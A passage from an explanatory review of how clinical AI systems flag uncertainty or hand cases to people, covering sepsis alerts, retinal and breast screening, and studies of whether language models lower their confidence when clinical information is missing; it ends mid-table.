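All the differences between forecast and observation were statistically significant except the one for intensive care. Mortality was 1.9 percentage points below the forecast, which corresponds to 22 more survivors, but only 0.8 points below the earlier rate. The rest of the estimated benefit comes from the forecast that deaths would have risen, so it depends on how well the statistical model accounted for winter and other changes. The fall in mortality was significant at only one of the two hospitals.

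The nurses' replies suggest how the alert might have helped. In over half of the cases, they said they would notify a doctor immediately, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. For a typical 80-year-old man, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse gave this reply and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. But nurses were presumably more likely to notify a doctor about patients who looked seriously ill, who might have received antibiotics sooner anyway.

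The study had no control group from the same period. Boussina and colleagues report that no other quality improvement program was running at the time, but the alert came with training and frequent feedback for nurses, which may have made them more attentive to sepsis. The researchers call for randomized trials at several hospitals.

Even a randomized trial of the whole system would not show whether the indeterminate label saved lives. The nurses received the risk score, the list of reasons, the training and the alert together, and no group used COMPOSER without the label. The label is also expected to reduce false alarms, mostly for patients without sepsis, but the study measured outcomes only for patients with sepsis. Each nurse received about 1.65 alerts per month, which is not overwhelming, but the study does not show how many more there would have been without the label.

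### COMPOSER-LLM and the clinical notes

COMPOSER's successor, COMPOSER-LLM, uses information from the clinical notes when the risk score is close to the alarm threshold. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. They added a language model, Mixtral 8x7B, to read the notes. The system treats scores from 0.5 to 0.75 as uncertain. Patients with these scores are a different group from the indeterminate patients, for whom the original model gives no score.

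When a patient's score is uncertain, the language model searches the notes for signs such as confusion, low urine output or a positive influenza test. A separate calculation uses these signs to rank 19 conditions, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis. The alarm goes off if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model finds a suspected bacterial infection. A score above 0.75 triggers the alarm regardless of the notes.

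This method can recover facts missing from the model's numerical input if somebody has already written them down. It depends on doctors writing their notes in time, and it cannot supply a test result that does not exist.

The team tested the system on 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024, all with at least one COMPOSER score above 0.5. The share of alarms that were correct rose from 25.1% with COMPOSER alone to 58.2%, while both versions detected 70.8% of the sepsis cases. The scoring rule probably exaggerates the improvement, because some needless alarms may not have counted as false. For a patient with sepsis, an alarm counted as correct if severe sepsis was anywhere in the top five diagnoses, but for a patient without sepsis, it counted as false only if severe sepsis ranked first. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial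 infection when the alarm went off, so a doctor's attention might still have helped them.

The system ran in silent mode, meaning staff never saw its alerts. The test measured accuracy under real conditions, including incomplete notes, but not the effect on care. A later multicenter study, *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups*, used COMPOSER to divide patients with suspected sepsis into "probable" and "possible" cases. This division also relies on the risk score, not the indeterminate label.

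### CPMORS: when both outcomes remain possible

A model can also use conformal prediction to flag patients who resemble both groups, like B in the example above. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, CPMORS, which uses data from the first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether a patient with sepsis will die in hospital.

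CPMORS calculates one p-value for survival and one for death, and keeps every outcome whose p-value is above a limit set by the user's choice of confidence level. Yang and colleagues give the example of a patient with p-values of 0.37 for survival and 0.08 for death. At 95% confidence the limit is 0.05, so both outcomes remain possible and the model flags the patient for review. At 85% the limit is 0.15, so the model predicts survival. At 60% the limit is 0.40, so neither outcome remains, which would mark the patient as unlike the known cases.

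The team built the model with records from a Boston hospital and tested it on other patients from that hospital and on a database from 208 hospitals across the United States. At 90% confidence, it gave these results:

| Result | Boston (4,187 patients) | Outside database (10,362 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome, correct | 60.2% | 49.6% |
| One outcome, wrong | 10.5% | 11.8% |
| Both possible, flagged for review | 29.4% | 38.6% |

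The model flagged more patients in the unfamiliar hospitals, which is what a clinician would want. Its error rate rose only slightly, from 10.5% to 11.8%, as a share of all patients, including those for whom it gave no definite answer. Among patients with a definite prediction, it was wrong for 14.8% in Boston and 19.2% elsewhere. Its predictions of survival were right about 95% of the time in both databases, but its predictions of death were right for only 52% of patients in Boston and 46% elsewhere. A doctor might take "90% confidence" to mean that nine in ten predicted deaths would occur, when only about half did.

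Yang and colleagues interpret the flag as a sign that the model has too little information to tell survivors from nonsurvivors. They found that among flagged patients, the most important variables barely differed between the two groups, and they conclude that doctors should obtain new information. The flag does not indicate what information to obtain, and the study did not test whether any would resolve the doubt. The team also excluded patients with more than 30% of their data missing, so the results do not show how the flag works on the least complete records.

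CPMORS never ruled out both outcomes at 90% confidence, even in the outside database, where 93 of the 103 variables differed significantly from those in Boston. It may still have missed unusual patients, because it measures how unusual a patient is by the model's own predicted probability, whereas COMPOSER compares patient profiles. A highly unusual patient can receive a confident probability from CPMORS and therefore no flag.

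### SepsisLab: naming the missing test

SepsisLab comes closest to showing clinicians what information is missing. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023) first interviewed six clinicians who had used a sepsis alarm sold by Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. All six ignored it. They complained that it often went off after they had started treatment and that its score did not help them decide what to do next. Several wanted help choosing tests.

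SepsisLab estimates the risk of sepsis now and over the next four hours, and shows a range around the estimate. It then lists the five missing laboratory tests that would most reduce the uncertainty. Before ordering any tests, a clinician can select one or more, such as lactate and the white blood cell count, and see how the estimate and its range would probably change.

The model has to fill in missing values, and the algorithm in *SepsisLab* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) carries the uncertainty of each one through to the predicted risk. COMPOSER would treat a filled-in average lactate as an ordinary input, but in SepsisLab the possible error in that value widens the range of predicted risk. In The Microbiologist, Yin explains that if the model cannot estimate an important value accurately, someone should measure it. The *SepsisLab* experiments on three hospital datasets showed that this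 kind of uncertainty is dominant early in a hospital stay, when few results are available.

*Human Centred AI Tool for Sepsis Management*, an article on HealthManagement.org, reports that adding 8% more data reduced the model's uncertainty by 70% and increased its accuracy by 11%. This suggests that a few well-chosen measurements can remove much of the uncertainty. But the test that reduces uncertainty the most is not always the most useful for the patient, because a result changes the decision to treat only if it moves the risk across the doctor's threshold. SepsisLab also cannot suggest a test outside its list of variables.

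Zhang and colleagues had six clinicians evaluate a prototype that used stored patient records. The clinicians were very interested in using it in their daily work and saw it as more of a collaborator than the existing alarm. Their opinions support the design but cannot show whether doctors would order the suggested tests during a busy shift, or whether patients would get the right treatment sooner as a result.

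## Retinal and breast screening systems that hand uncertain images to people

COMPOSER can often score an "indeterminate" patient an hour later, once new measurements arrive. A screening program usually has one visit and one set of images, so it needs a rule for who judges an image when the software does not. In Thai clinics that used Google's software for diabetic eye disease, patients had to see a specialist if the software rejected their photographs. In German breast screening, software from the Berlin company Vara labels mammograms whose cancer scores are very low or very high and leaves the rest to radiologists.

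### "Ungradable" photographs in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness if nobody catches it early. Thailand aims to screen 60% of its people with diabetes each year but has only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, whose answer can take up to ten weeks. Google's system could in principle grade a photograph in under ten minutes.

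Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that had the system. When a photograph fell below a quality threshold, the system treated it as ungradable. MIT Technology Review reports that this happened to more than a fifth of the photographs. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and set the threshold to protect its accuracy, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

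An ungradable result is full abstention, because the nurse learns that the system gave no answer. Unlike COMPOSER's label, it also shows that the missing information is a usable picture, so the nurse can look for better light and try again.

If that failed, the patient had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing rejected photographs. Editing might have done harm, since a brighter picture could pass a quality check without showing any more of the retina.

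Referral also takes up specialists' time, which the system was supposed to save. If Thailand met its screening target and one patient in five needed a visit because of an unreadable photograph, each of the 200 specialists would have 2,700 such visits a year. This is only a rough estimate, because the published rejection rate is per photograph, not per patient.

The nurses were especially frustrated when they believed a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. Most told Beede and colleagues that they could recognize retinopathy but not judge its severity. One said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." A nurse with this skill could sometimes clear a patient whose photograph the system rejected, but could not decide how urgently an abnormal eye needed treatment.

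The nurses thought they were right about the rejected photographs, but that is their own opinion, and even specialists miss disease. It would have been cheaper to send the rejected photograph to a remote specialist, as the clinics did before, and have the patient travel only if the specialist could not read it either. Google's team considered training nurses to use their own judgment in borderline cases and adapting the model to imperfect pictures.

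Figures from Scotland, where Google's system was not in use, show why a clinic should not dismiss ungradable photographs. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports on 3,567 people whose first screening produced ungradable images. At their next screening, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had it, and 28.4% had ungradable images again. About one in seven of those with gradable images the second time therefore had the disease. Photographs might never be enough for people whose images are repeatedly ungradable. The Scottish program examines patients with a slit lamp, a type of microscope, when it cannot get satisfactory photographs.

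### What the Thai accuracy figures cover

*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports the accuracy of Google's system at nine Thai primary care sites. Among 7,651 patients, the system detected 91.4% of those with sight-threatening retinopathy, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

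These results support using the system's grades, but they do not show whether it rejected the right photographs. The clinics referred 31.5% of patients, a figure that combines patients with signs of disease, poor eyesight or ungradable images. An earlier test, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues' *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), used 25,326 Thai images already known to be gradable. A system can be highly accurate on such images and still reject many of the photographs taken in a clinic.

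Yuan and Lee (2022) write in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the 2022 study, that software might judge image quality more objectively than busy staff, but that this remains unproven. They also warn that better screening does not help patients who cannot get specialist care afterwards. Google has continued to use the system, which had screened over 200,000 patients worldwide when the company published its undated article *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*. One lesson in the article is that training data should reflect the varied image quality of real clinics.

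### Decision referral in breast screening

An image can be uncertain because it is poor, like a blurred retinal photograph, or because it leaves open whether a shadow is cancer, as a technically good mammogram can. In the German screening program, which invites women aged 50 to 69, two radiologists independently read four X-ray images of each woman. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

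Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed "decision referral" as a way to divide this work. A neural network gives each exam a score from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks, and two thresholds determine what happens next:

| Score | Label | What the radiologist sees |
|---|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | Normal | A report already filled in as normal |
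| Between the thresholds | None | The images alone |
| Above the upper threshold | Suspicious | The images alone, then a warning if the radiologist finds nothing suspicious |

The warning, called the safety net, appears only after the radiologist has reached a conclusion, so that it does not influence the first reading.

Leibig and colleagues simulated this procedure on stored exams. Using one set of exams, they set the lower threshold so that a chosen share of cancers fell below it, and the upper threshold so that a chosen share of normal exams fell above it. They then tested the thresholds on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two other screening sites. The table shows some of the settings they tried.

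| Cancers below lower threshold (as set) | Normal exams above upper threshold (as set) | Normal exams labeled normal | Cancers found | Normal exams cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| 3% | 2% | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| 1% | 2% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| 3% | 1% | 63.0% | 88.4% | 95.0% |
| 3% | 5% | 63.0% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| One radiologist without AI | n/a | n/a | 87.2% | 93.4% |
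| AI alone | n/a | n/a | 84.6% | 91.3% |

The first three rows show the effect of the lower threshold. Suppose 100,000 women attend screening and 600 have cancer, which is close to the German rate. Raising the threshold from the 3% setting to the 5% setting increases coverage, the share of cases the system decides, by adding almost 11,000 normal exams. A radiologist who accepts all the labels then misses about nine more cancers but raises about 900 fewer false alarms. If the threshold is instead lowered from the 3% setting to the 1% setting, the radiologist finds about seven more cancers, but the system returns about 18,000 normal exams to the radiologist.

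Lowering the upper threshold finds more cancers but raises more false alarms. If the threshold flags 5% of normal exams instead of 2%, the safety net finds about 14 more cancers among the same 100,000 women, and about 2,200 more healthy women go to a consensus conference. The right setting depends on how many false alarms a program will accept for each additional cancer found.

The AI alone was less accurate than a radiologist, but the two together did better than either alone. This was because the AI did better than radiologists on exams it scored very high or very low, and radiologists read the difficult exams in between.

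### What the simulation left out

The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every normal label and every warning. A real radiologist might correct a wrong label, but might also dismiss a correct warning.

The test data also contained only cancers that at least one of the two original radiologists had found. The simulation could therefore show the safety net catching a cancer that only one radiologist had missed, but not one that both had missed. It also could not count cancers that both radiologists and the AI missed.

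Counting these hidden cancers greatly changes the figures. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), a study of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service, followed women for 39 months after screening. The first radiologist had found 43.7% of the cancers and the AI 54.1%, both far below the percentages in the German simulation. The two studies differ in other ways too, but a label that looks safe when judged against what radiologists found at the time may look less safe after several years of follow-up.

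In the British study, the team also tried the system at 12 sites and had to recalibrate its threshold because the new cases differed too much from the earlier ones. In decision referral, a similar shift would change which exams are labelled normal even if the thresholds stayed the same. A hospital that buys such a system would need to keep checking how many exams fall on each side of the thresholds.

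### The PRAIM study

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, tested decision referral in ordinary practice. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every exam, but exams the AI labelled normal received less attention.

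The 119 radiologists could choose for each exam whether to use Vara's viewer, which displayed the labels and warnings, or their usual software. An exam belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used Vara's viewer. This group had 260,739 women, and the control group had 201,079. The researchers then adjusted the results for differences between the groups:

| Result | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
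|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The adjusted detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The small difference in adjusted recall rates was not statistically significant.

More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct and may never do so. Their adjusted rate was 1.4 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 0.8 without it. For invasive cancer the rates were 5.2 and 4.8, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore found more cancers in the AI group but has not yet shown that more women benefited. Follow-up over two to three years should show whether fewer women in the AI group develop cancer between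 screenings.

### Cancers with a normal label

Vara's software labeled 262,055 exams normal, 56.7% of the total. Radiologists found 45 cancers among these exams, about one in 5,800, compared with about one in 70 among the other exams. The label worked very well for sorting exams by risk. But 45 is a minimum, because it excludes any cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

Radiologists may have missed more cancers when they could see the AI's "normal" label. In the AI group they found 20 cancers among 154,891 exams labeled normal. In the control group they found 25 among 107,164, and at that rate the AI group would have had about 36. These are raw counts, so the difference of 16 could be due to chance or to differences between the women and the radiologists in the two groups. It could also be due to automation bias. With Vara's viewer, radiologists typically spent 16 seconds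 on an exam labeled normal and 30 seconds on one with no label. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the labels may prevent unnecessary recalls through automation bias.

Radiologists still sent 8,032 of the exams labeled normal in the AI group to a consensus conference, which recalled 1,905 women to find the 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read any exam labeled normal. The adjusted detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's, with 15.0% fewer recalls and 56.7% less reading. Like the count of 45 cancers, this calculation treats women whose cancer nobody detected as healthy, which weakens its support for automation.

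### What the safety net added

In the AI group, 3,959 exams scored above the upper threshold. Radiologists had already marked many as suspicious, so the warning appeared for 2,233. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of these cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of the women recalled after a warning had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the AI group.

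Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers, 12% of all cancers in the group, would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong, because each exam had a second reader who might have found the cancer independently. In the simulation by Leibig and colleagues, a second radiologist had found every cancer that the safety net caught. The figure of 204 is therefore better read as an upper limit on how many extra cancers the warnings helped find.

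Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings. Some of these women may have had an early cancer, while others may have avoided an unnecessary recall. Follow-up is needed to tell these cases apart.

### The radiologists' choice of viewer

PRAIM did not randomize women, and radiologists chose which viewer to use for each exam. Their list of cases showed which exams were labeled normal. Some radiologists read those exams in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. This moved easy cases into the AI group and cancers into the control group, which would make the AI appear to find fewer cancers than it did.

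The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They estimated the probability *e* that each exam would end up in the AI group, given its two readers and whether it had a normal label. They then used overlap weighting, which gives each exam in the AI group a weight of 1 − *e* and each control exam a weight of *e*. Suppose a pair of radiologists had 100 exams labeled normal and read 90 with AI. Those 90 exams get a weight of 0.1 each and the other ten get 0.9 each, so the two sets have the same total weight of nine.

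The adjustment accounts for who read an exam and whether it had a normal label, but not for everything a radiologist might notice before choosing a viewer. It also gives little weight to radiologists who almost always or almost never used the AI, so the result mostly describes those who switched between viewers. The table above shows that without the adjustment, the AI group had more recalls than the control group, not fewer.

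Eisemann and colleagues tested their method with a placebo comparison in which there should have been no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. This is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a remaining bias of about 10% is hard to rule out. Such a bias could account for a good part of the 17.6% increase. Vara also had an interest in the outcome, as its employees took part in both studies and it funded the simulation.

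The Swedish MASAI trial, which Eisemann and colleagues cite, did randomize women. It used an AI risk score to decide whether one radiologist or two should read an exam, and found about 20% more cancers, although the lower bound of the confidence interval was zero. The recall rate rose from 2.0% to 2.2%. The similar result makes a real increase in detection more plausible, but the trial tested a different way of dividing the work between AI and radiologists.

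### Uncertainty separate from the cancer score

Decision referral uses one number as both the cancer score and the measure of doubt, so an exam counts as uncertain only if its score is in the middle. A cancer that looks unlike those in the training data may get a very low score and be labelled normal, just as an unusual patient can get a confident prediction from CPMORS.

A developer could measure uncertainty separately, for example by training five networks and comparing their scores. Suppose the lower threshold is 0.05 and two exams have the same average score of 0.02. All five networks give the first exam 0.02, while four give the second exam 0 and one gives it 0.10. Decision referral labels both exams normal, but a rule that also considers disagreement could send the second to a radiologist. This would help only if the networks disagree more often about cancers than about unusual but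 harmless findings.

To find out which rule routes exams better, researchers would have to let each rule label the same number of exams normal, then count the cancers among them over the following years. Neither Leibig and colleagues nor Eisemann and colleagues did this, so the German results do not show which rule is better. They do suggest that a separate measure could help most by clearing more women who have no cancer. Only 45 of the 2,881 cancers that radiologists detected in PRAIM had a normal label, so a better rule could correct the label for few of the known cancers. But about 197,000 women with no detected cancer had exams without a normal label. If a measure safely cleared even a quarter of them, each reader would have almost 50,000 fewer exams to read in full.

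Neither kind of measure can detect a tumor that the mammogram does not show. A woman with such a tumor would need another type of scan to find it. Leibig and colleagues mention an earlier commercial system that selects women whom both radiologists have cleared but who might still benefit from an MRI or ultrasound scan. Vara's normal label does not suggest any further test.

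## Whether language models lower their confidence when clinical information is missing

The effect of missing information is easier to test in a language model than in a mammogram screening system, because the model reads a case as text and a researcher can delete part of it. If the deleted fact matters, the model will be right less often, and its stated confidence should fall by about as much. Suppose a model is right in 80% of complete cases and 50% of shortened ones. If it states 85% confidence in both, a doctor cannot tell from its confidence that anything is missing.

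Some tests of missing information leave all the clinical details in place and only add a warning that some may be missing, or delete the right answer from a list of options. Others withhold part of the patient's history, which is closer to what happens in a clinic.

### Warnings that details may be missing

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) drew 500 four-option questions at random from MedMCQA, a collection based on Indian medical entrance examinations. Five models answered each question and stated their confidence. The researchers then repeated the questions with three warnings of increasing strength. The mildest was that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest was that the information might not be enough for a fully certain diagnosis and that the model should answer cautiously if uncertain.

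The table compares results with no warning and with the strongest warning. The calibration gap is mean confidence minus accuracy. Confident errors are the share of all questions answered wrongly with more than 80% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration gap (points) | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% → 83.6% | 80.9% → 79.8% | −1.9 → −3.8 | 3.4% → 2.8% |
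| GPT-4o | 78.4% → 80.4% | 90.9% → 89.5% | 12.5 → 9.1 | 18.0% → 13.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% → 68.2% | 90.1% → 86.0% | 19.5 → 17.8 | 24.8% → 16.2% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 75.0% → 75.0% | 90.8% → 89.5% | 15.8 → 14.5 | 22.2% → 21.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% → 49.6% | 98.7% → 97.1% | 48.9 → 47.5 | 49.8% → 49.2% |

Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude that the models fail to process signs of uncertainty. But the warning about missing details removed no information from the questions, and accuracy hardly changed, so steady confidence was arguably correct. A model that cut its confidence to 50% whenever a prompt mentioned missing details would have been worse calibrated.

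A cautionary sentence does little to reduce a model's existing overconfidence. Mistral still stated 97% confidence after the strongest warning, though it was right half the time. GPT-4o-mini improved the most, making about a third fewer confident errors. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident throughout and rarely made a confident error, so it did not follow the pattern of the older and smaller models.

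### Questions without a right answer

In a second test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted only that choice as right.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Mean confidence, original → changed questions | Confident errors | Share of wrong answers that were confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.9% → 69.1% | 18.6% | 23% |
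| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 90.9% → 86.3% | 42.8% | 69% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 90.1% → 87.1% | 42.4% | 67% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 15.6% | 90.8% → 97.0% | 82.8% | 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 98.7% → 99.8% | 76.0% | Almost 100% |

GPT-5 refused to answer half as often as GPT-4o, but it lowered its confidence more when it chose a wrong option. A clinician who ignored every answer at 80% confidence or less would have been left with about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions from GPT-5 and 43 from GPT-4o, while one who looked only for refusals would have preferred GPT-4o. But GPT-5's confidence fell by only 12 points while its accuracy fell from 83% to 19%, and the two small models became more confident.

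Small differences in these tables deserve little weight because some figures are inconsistent. For example, the paper gives LLaMA-3's rate of wrong choices as 79.8%, which is lower than its rate of confident errors. The last column above instead uses 84.4%, the share of questions on which the model did not abstain.

The description of the patient was still complete in this test, although the paper treats it as a test of missing clinical information. A doctor who recognized the disease but could not find it among the options would say "none of these". Without that option, the model had to pick a wrong disease or answer, incorrectly, that the information was insufficient. Some of its failures may come from the wording of the test.

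Any multiple-choice question also gives the model a short list of possible diagnoses, which a real patient does not, and prevents it from asking for a fact or ordering a test. Such questions can show that a model is overconfident, but not whether it would recognize which fact it lacks.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues also compared stated confidence with the probability each model computed internally for its chosen option. LLaMA-3's internal probability averaged 28%, barely above the 25% expected from a random choice among four options, while its stated confidence was 97%. Mistral's internal probability was 66% and its stated confidence nearly 100%. For the GPT-4o models, the two measures were within about four points of each other, so using internal probabilities would not have corrected their overconfidence. The researchers could not obtain these probabilities for GPT-5 through its public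 interface.

### Questions with the context removed

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* from 20 datasets. It has over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. To remove information from three mathematics and science datasets, they deleted all the text before the final question. Other questions lacked necessary information from the start. For example, one question about a dog's prednisone dose gives the rate, 5 mg per kilogram, but not the dog's weight.

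A response counted as abstention if it admitted ignorance, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. By this generous standard, the models did almost perfectly on one set of questions with no known answer, but they abstained on almost none of the unanswerable questions in MediQ, a medical dataset. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well as one with 8 billion. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels in 88% of a sample, which is accurate enough to detect failures this large.

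Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training. They often invented the missing context and gave a definite answer, even when their written reasoning had expressed doubt. A clinician who reads only the final answer would miss that doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, but their answers do not show it.

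The models in *AbstentionBench* included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, and the two reasoning models were modified versions of smaller open models. The loss may also be avoidable, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds, on the same benchmark, that a different reward during training improves abstention. Tahermazandarani and colleagues suspect that the underlying cause is training on tasks that almost always have an answer, which teaches models to supply one.

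### Early lists and final diagnoses

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 published cases, giving them the information about each patient in stages. For each case, the models answered questions about possible diagnoses, tests, the final diagnosis and treatment. The newest models were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4.

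Early in each case, the models had to give a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain the findings so far. They failed this task more often than any other, and many failed it more than 80% of the time. With all the relevant information, every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study. In the study's 2023 predecessor, *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, ChatGPT got about 77% of final diagnoses right and did worst on the initial differential. Final diagnoses have become considerably more accurate since then, but the models still do worse on the differential.

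Rao and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models settle on one answer too early, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open. They may be right, but the scoring exaggerates the gap. To pass a differential question, a model had to select every correct disease and no incorrect ones. A model that classified each of ten diseases correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, would still fail about 65% of such questions. The study's statistical model of accuracy puts differentials only about 21 percentage points below final diagnoses, apparently because it gives credit for partly correct lists.

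The study did not measure confidence, so it is unknown whether a model that failed the early question was less confident in its answer. Rao and colleagues also left optional reasoning modes off, so the results may understate what the newer models can do. Models designed for reasoning still scored higher overall than the others. Together with *AbstentionBench*, this suggests that reasoning training can make a model better at diagnosis but less likely to indicate that a fact is missing.

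### Confidence as a consultation proceeds

The closest test of whether a model's confidence rises and falls with the information it has is in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026). They used 171 synthetic doctor-patient dialogues, 231 real ones, and 181 case reports from medical licensing questions, removing the answer options from the case reports so that the model had to name a diagnosis itself. Llama-3.1 and GPT-4.1 made a diagnosis from the first exchange or sentence alone, and again with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the information. Their accuracy rose almost linearly with the amount of information.

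The team then measured how well 27 methods of computing confidence followed this rise. The methods belong to three families. Token-level methods use the probabilities the model gave to the tokens (pieces of words) in its answer. Consistency methods ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. Verbalized methods ask the model how confident it is. For some of these methods, the table gives the correlation between confidence and accuracy across the six levels of information. A correlation of 1 means that the two rose together in a straight line.

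| Method | Llama-3.1: synthetic dialogues | Llama-3.1: real dialogues | Llama-3.1: case reports | GPT-4.1: synthetic dialogues | GPT-4.1: real dialogues | GPT-4.1: case reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.99 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Share of the most frequent answer | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Confidence stated directly | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
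| Confidence stated after an explanation | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Five guesses at the confidence | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Asking the model directly worked best among these methods, and GPT-4.1's confidence followed its accuracy almost perfectly. This result is more encouraging than those on MedMCQA, and the test is more relevant because the model actually had less information. The wording of the request also mattered a lot, since asking GPT-4.1 for five guesses at its confidence removed most of the relationship between confidence and accuracy.

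However, confidence can correlate highly with accuracy without falling far enough when information is missing. If accuracy rose from 20% to 60% while confidence rose from 90% to 92%, the correlation could be 1, but a doctor would see high confidence at every stage. Each correlation is also calculated from only six points, so a value below about 0.81 could easily be due to chance.

Average confidence rose as the dialogues went on, but at any point, confidence in an individual diagnosis was only a modest guide to whether that diagnosis was wrong. For GPT-4.1, the best verbalized method in each dataset had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance.

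The other two families of methods, token probability and consistency, don't measure whether the evidence is adequate. Ren and colleagues describe a model that wrote the wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", as five tokens. It gave the first token, "Ant", a very low probability, but the rest were nearly certain once "Ant" was written, so the average came to 75%. A model can also be consistent when the evidence is inadequate. If a patient reports only a fever, a model trained on many cases of flu may answer "flu" every time, although a cold or pneumonia would fit just as well.

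### One patient with stomach pain

Ren and colleagues work through a patient who reports only stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The model diagnoses appendicitis, and four methods give four levels of confidence:

| Method | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | Mean of 32%, 97% and nearly 100% for the three parts of "appendicitis" | 76% |
| Repeated answers | 10 of 15 answers were appendicitis | 67% |
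| Confidence stated after an explanation | The model's own judgment | 60% |
| MedConf | Comparison with criteria for appendicitis | 30% |

The first figure is high because the average includes two word endings that were nearly certain once the word had begun. Multiplying the three probabilities instead gives the whole word only a 31% chance. In the repeated answers, the other five diagnoses were all forms of gastroenteritis, an infection or inflammation of the stomach and bowel, so the sampling did reveal the main alternative.

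MedConf, the team's own method, first retrieves 15 passages about the proposed diagnosis from medical sources. The model condenses them into a list of criteria and rates the importance of each as strong, moderate or weak. It then marks each criterion as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said, and gives a score from 0 to 100.

For this patient, the list had eight criteria, of which nausea and fever were supported and none were contradicted. The missing items included pain in the lower right of the abdomen, tenderness there on examination, a raised white blood cell count and a scan. Like ConfiDx, MedConf shows which facts a doctor could look for. The other three percentages don't provide this information.

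An illustration in the paper continues the consultation to show good and bad behavior. Its confidence values are invented, except for the 30% in the first row, which is MedConf's score from the worked example above.

| Information so far | Unreliable confidence | Reliable confidence |
|---|---|---|
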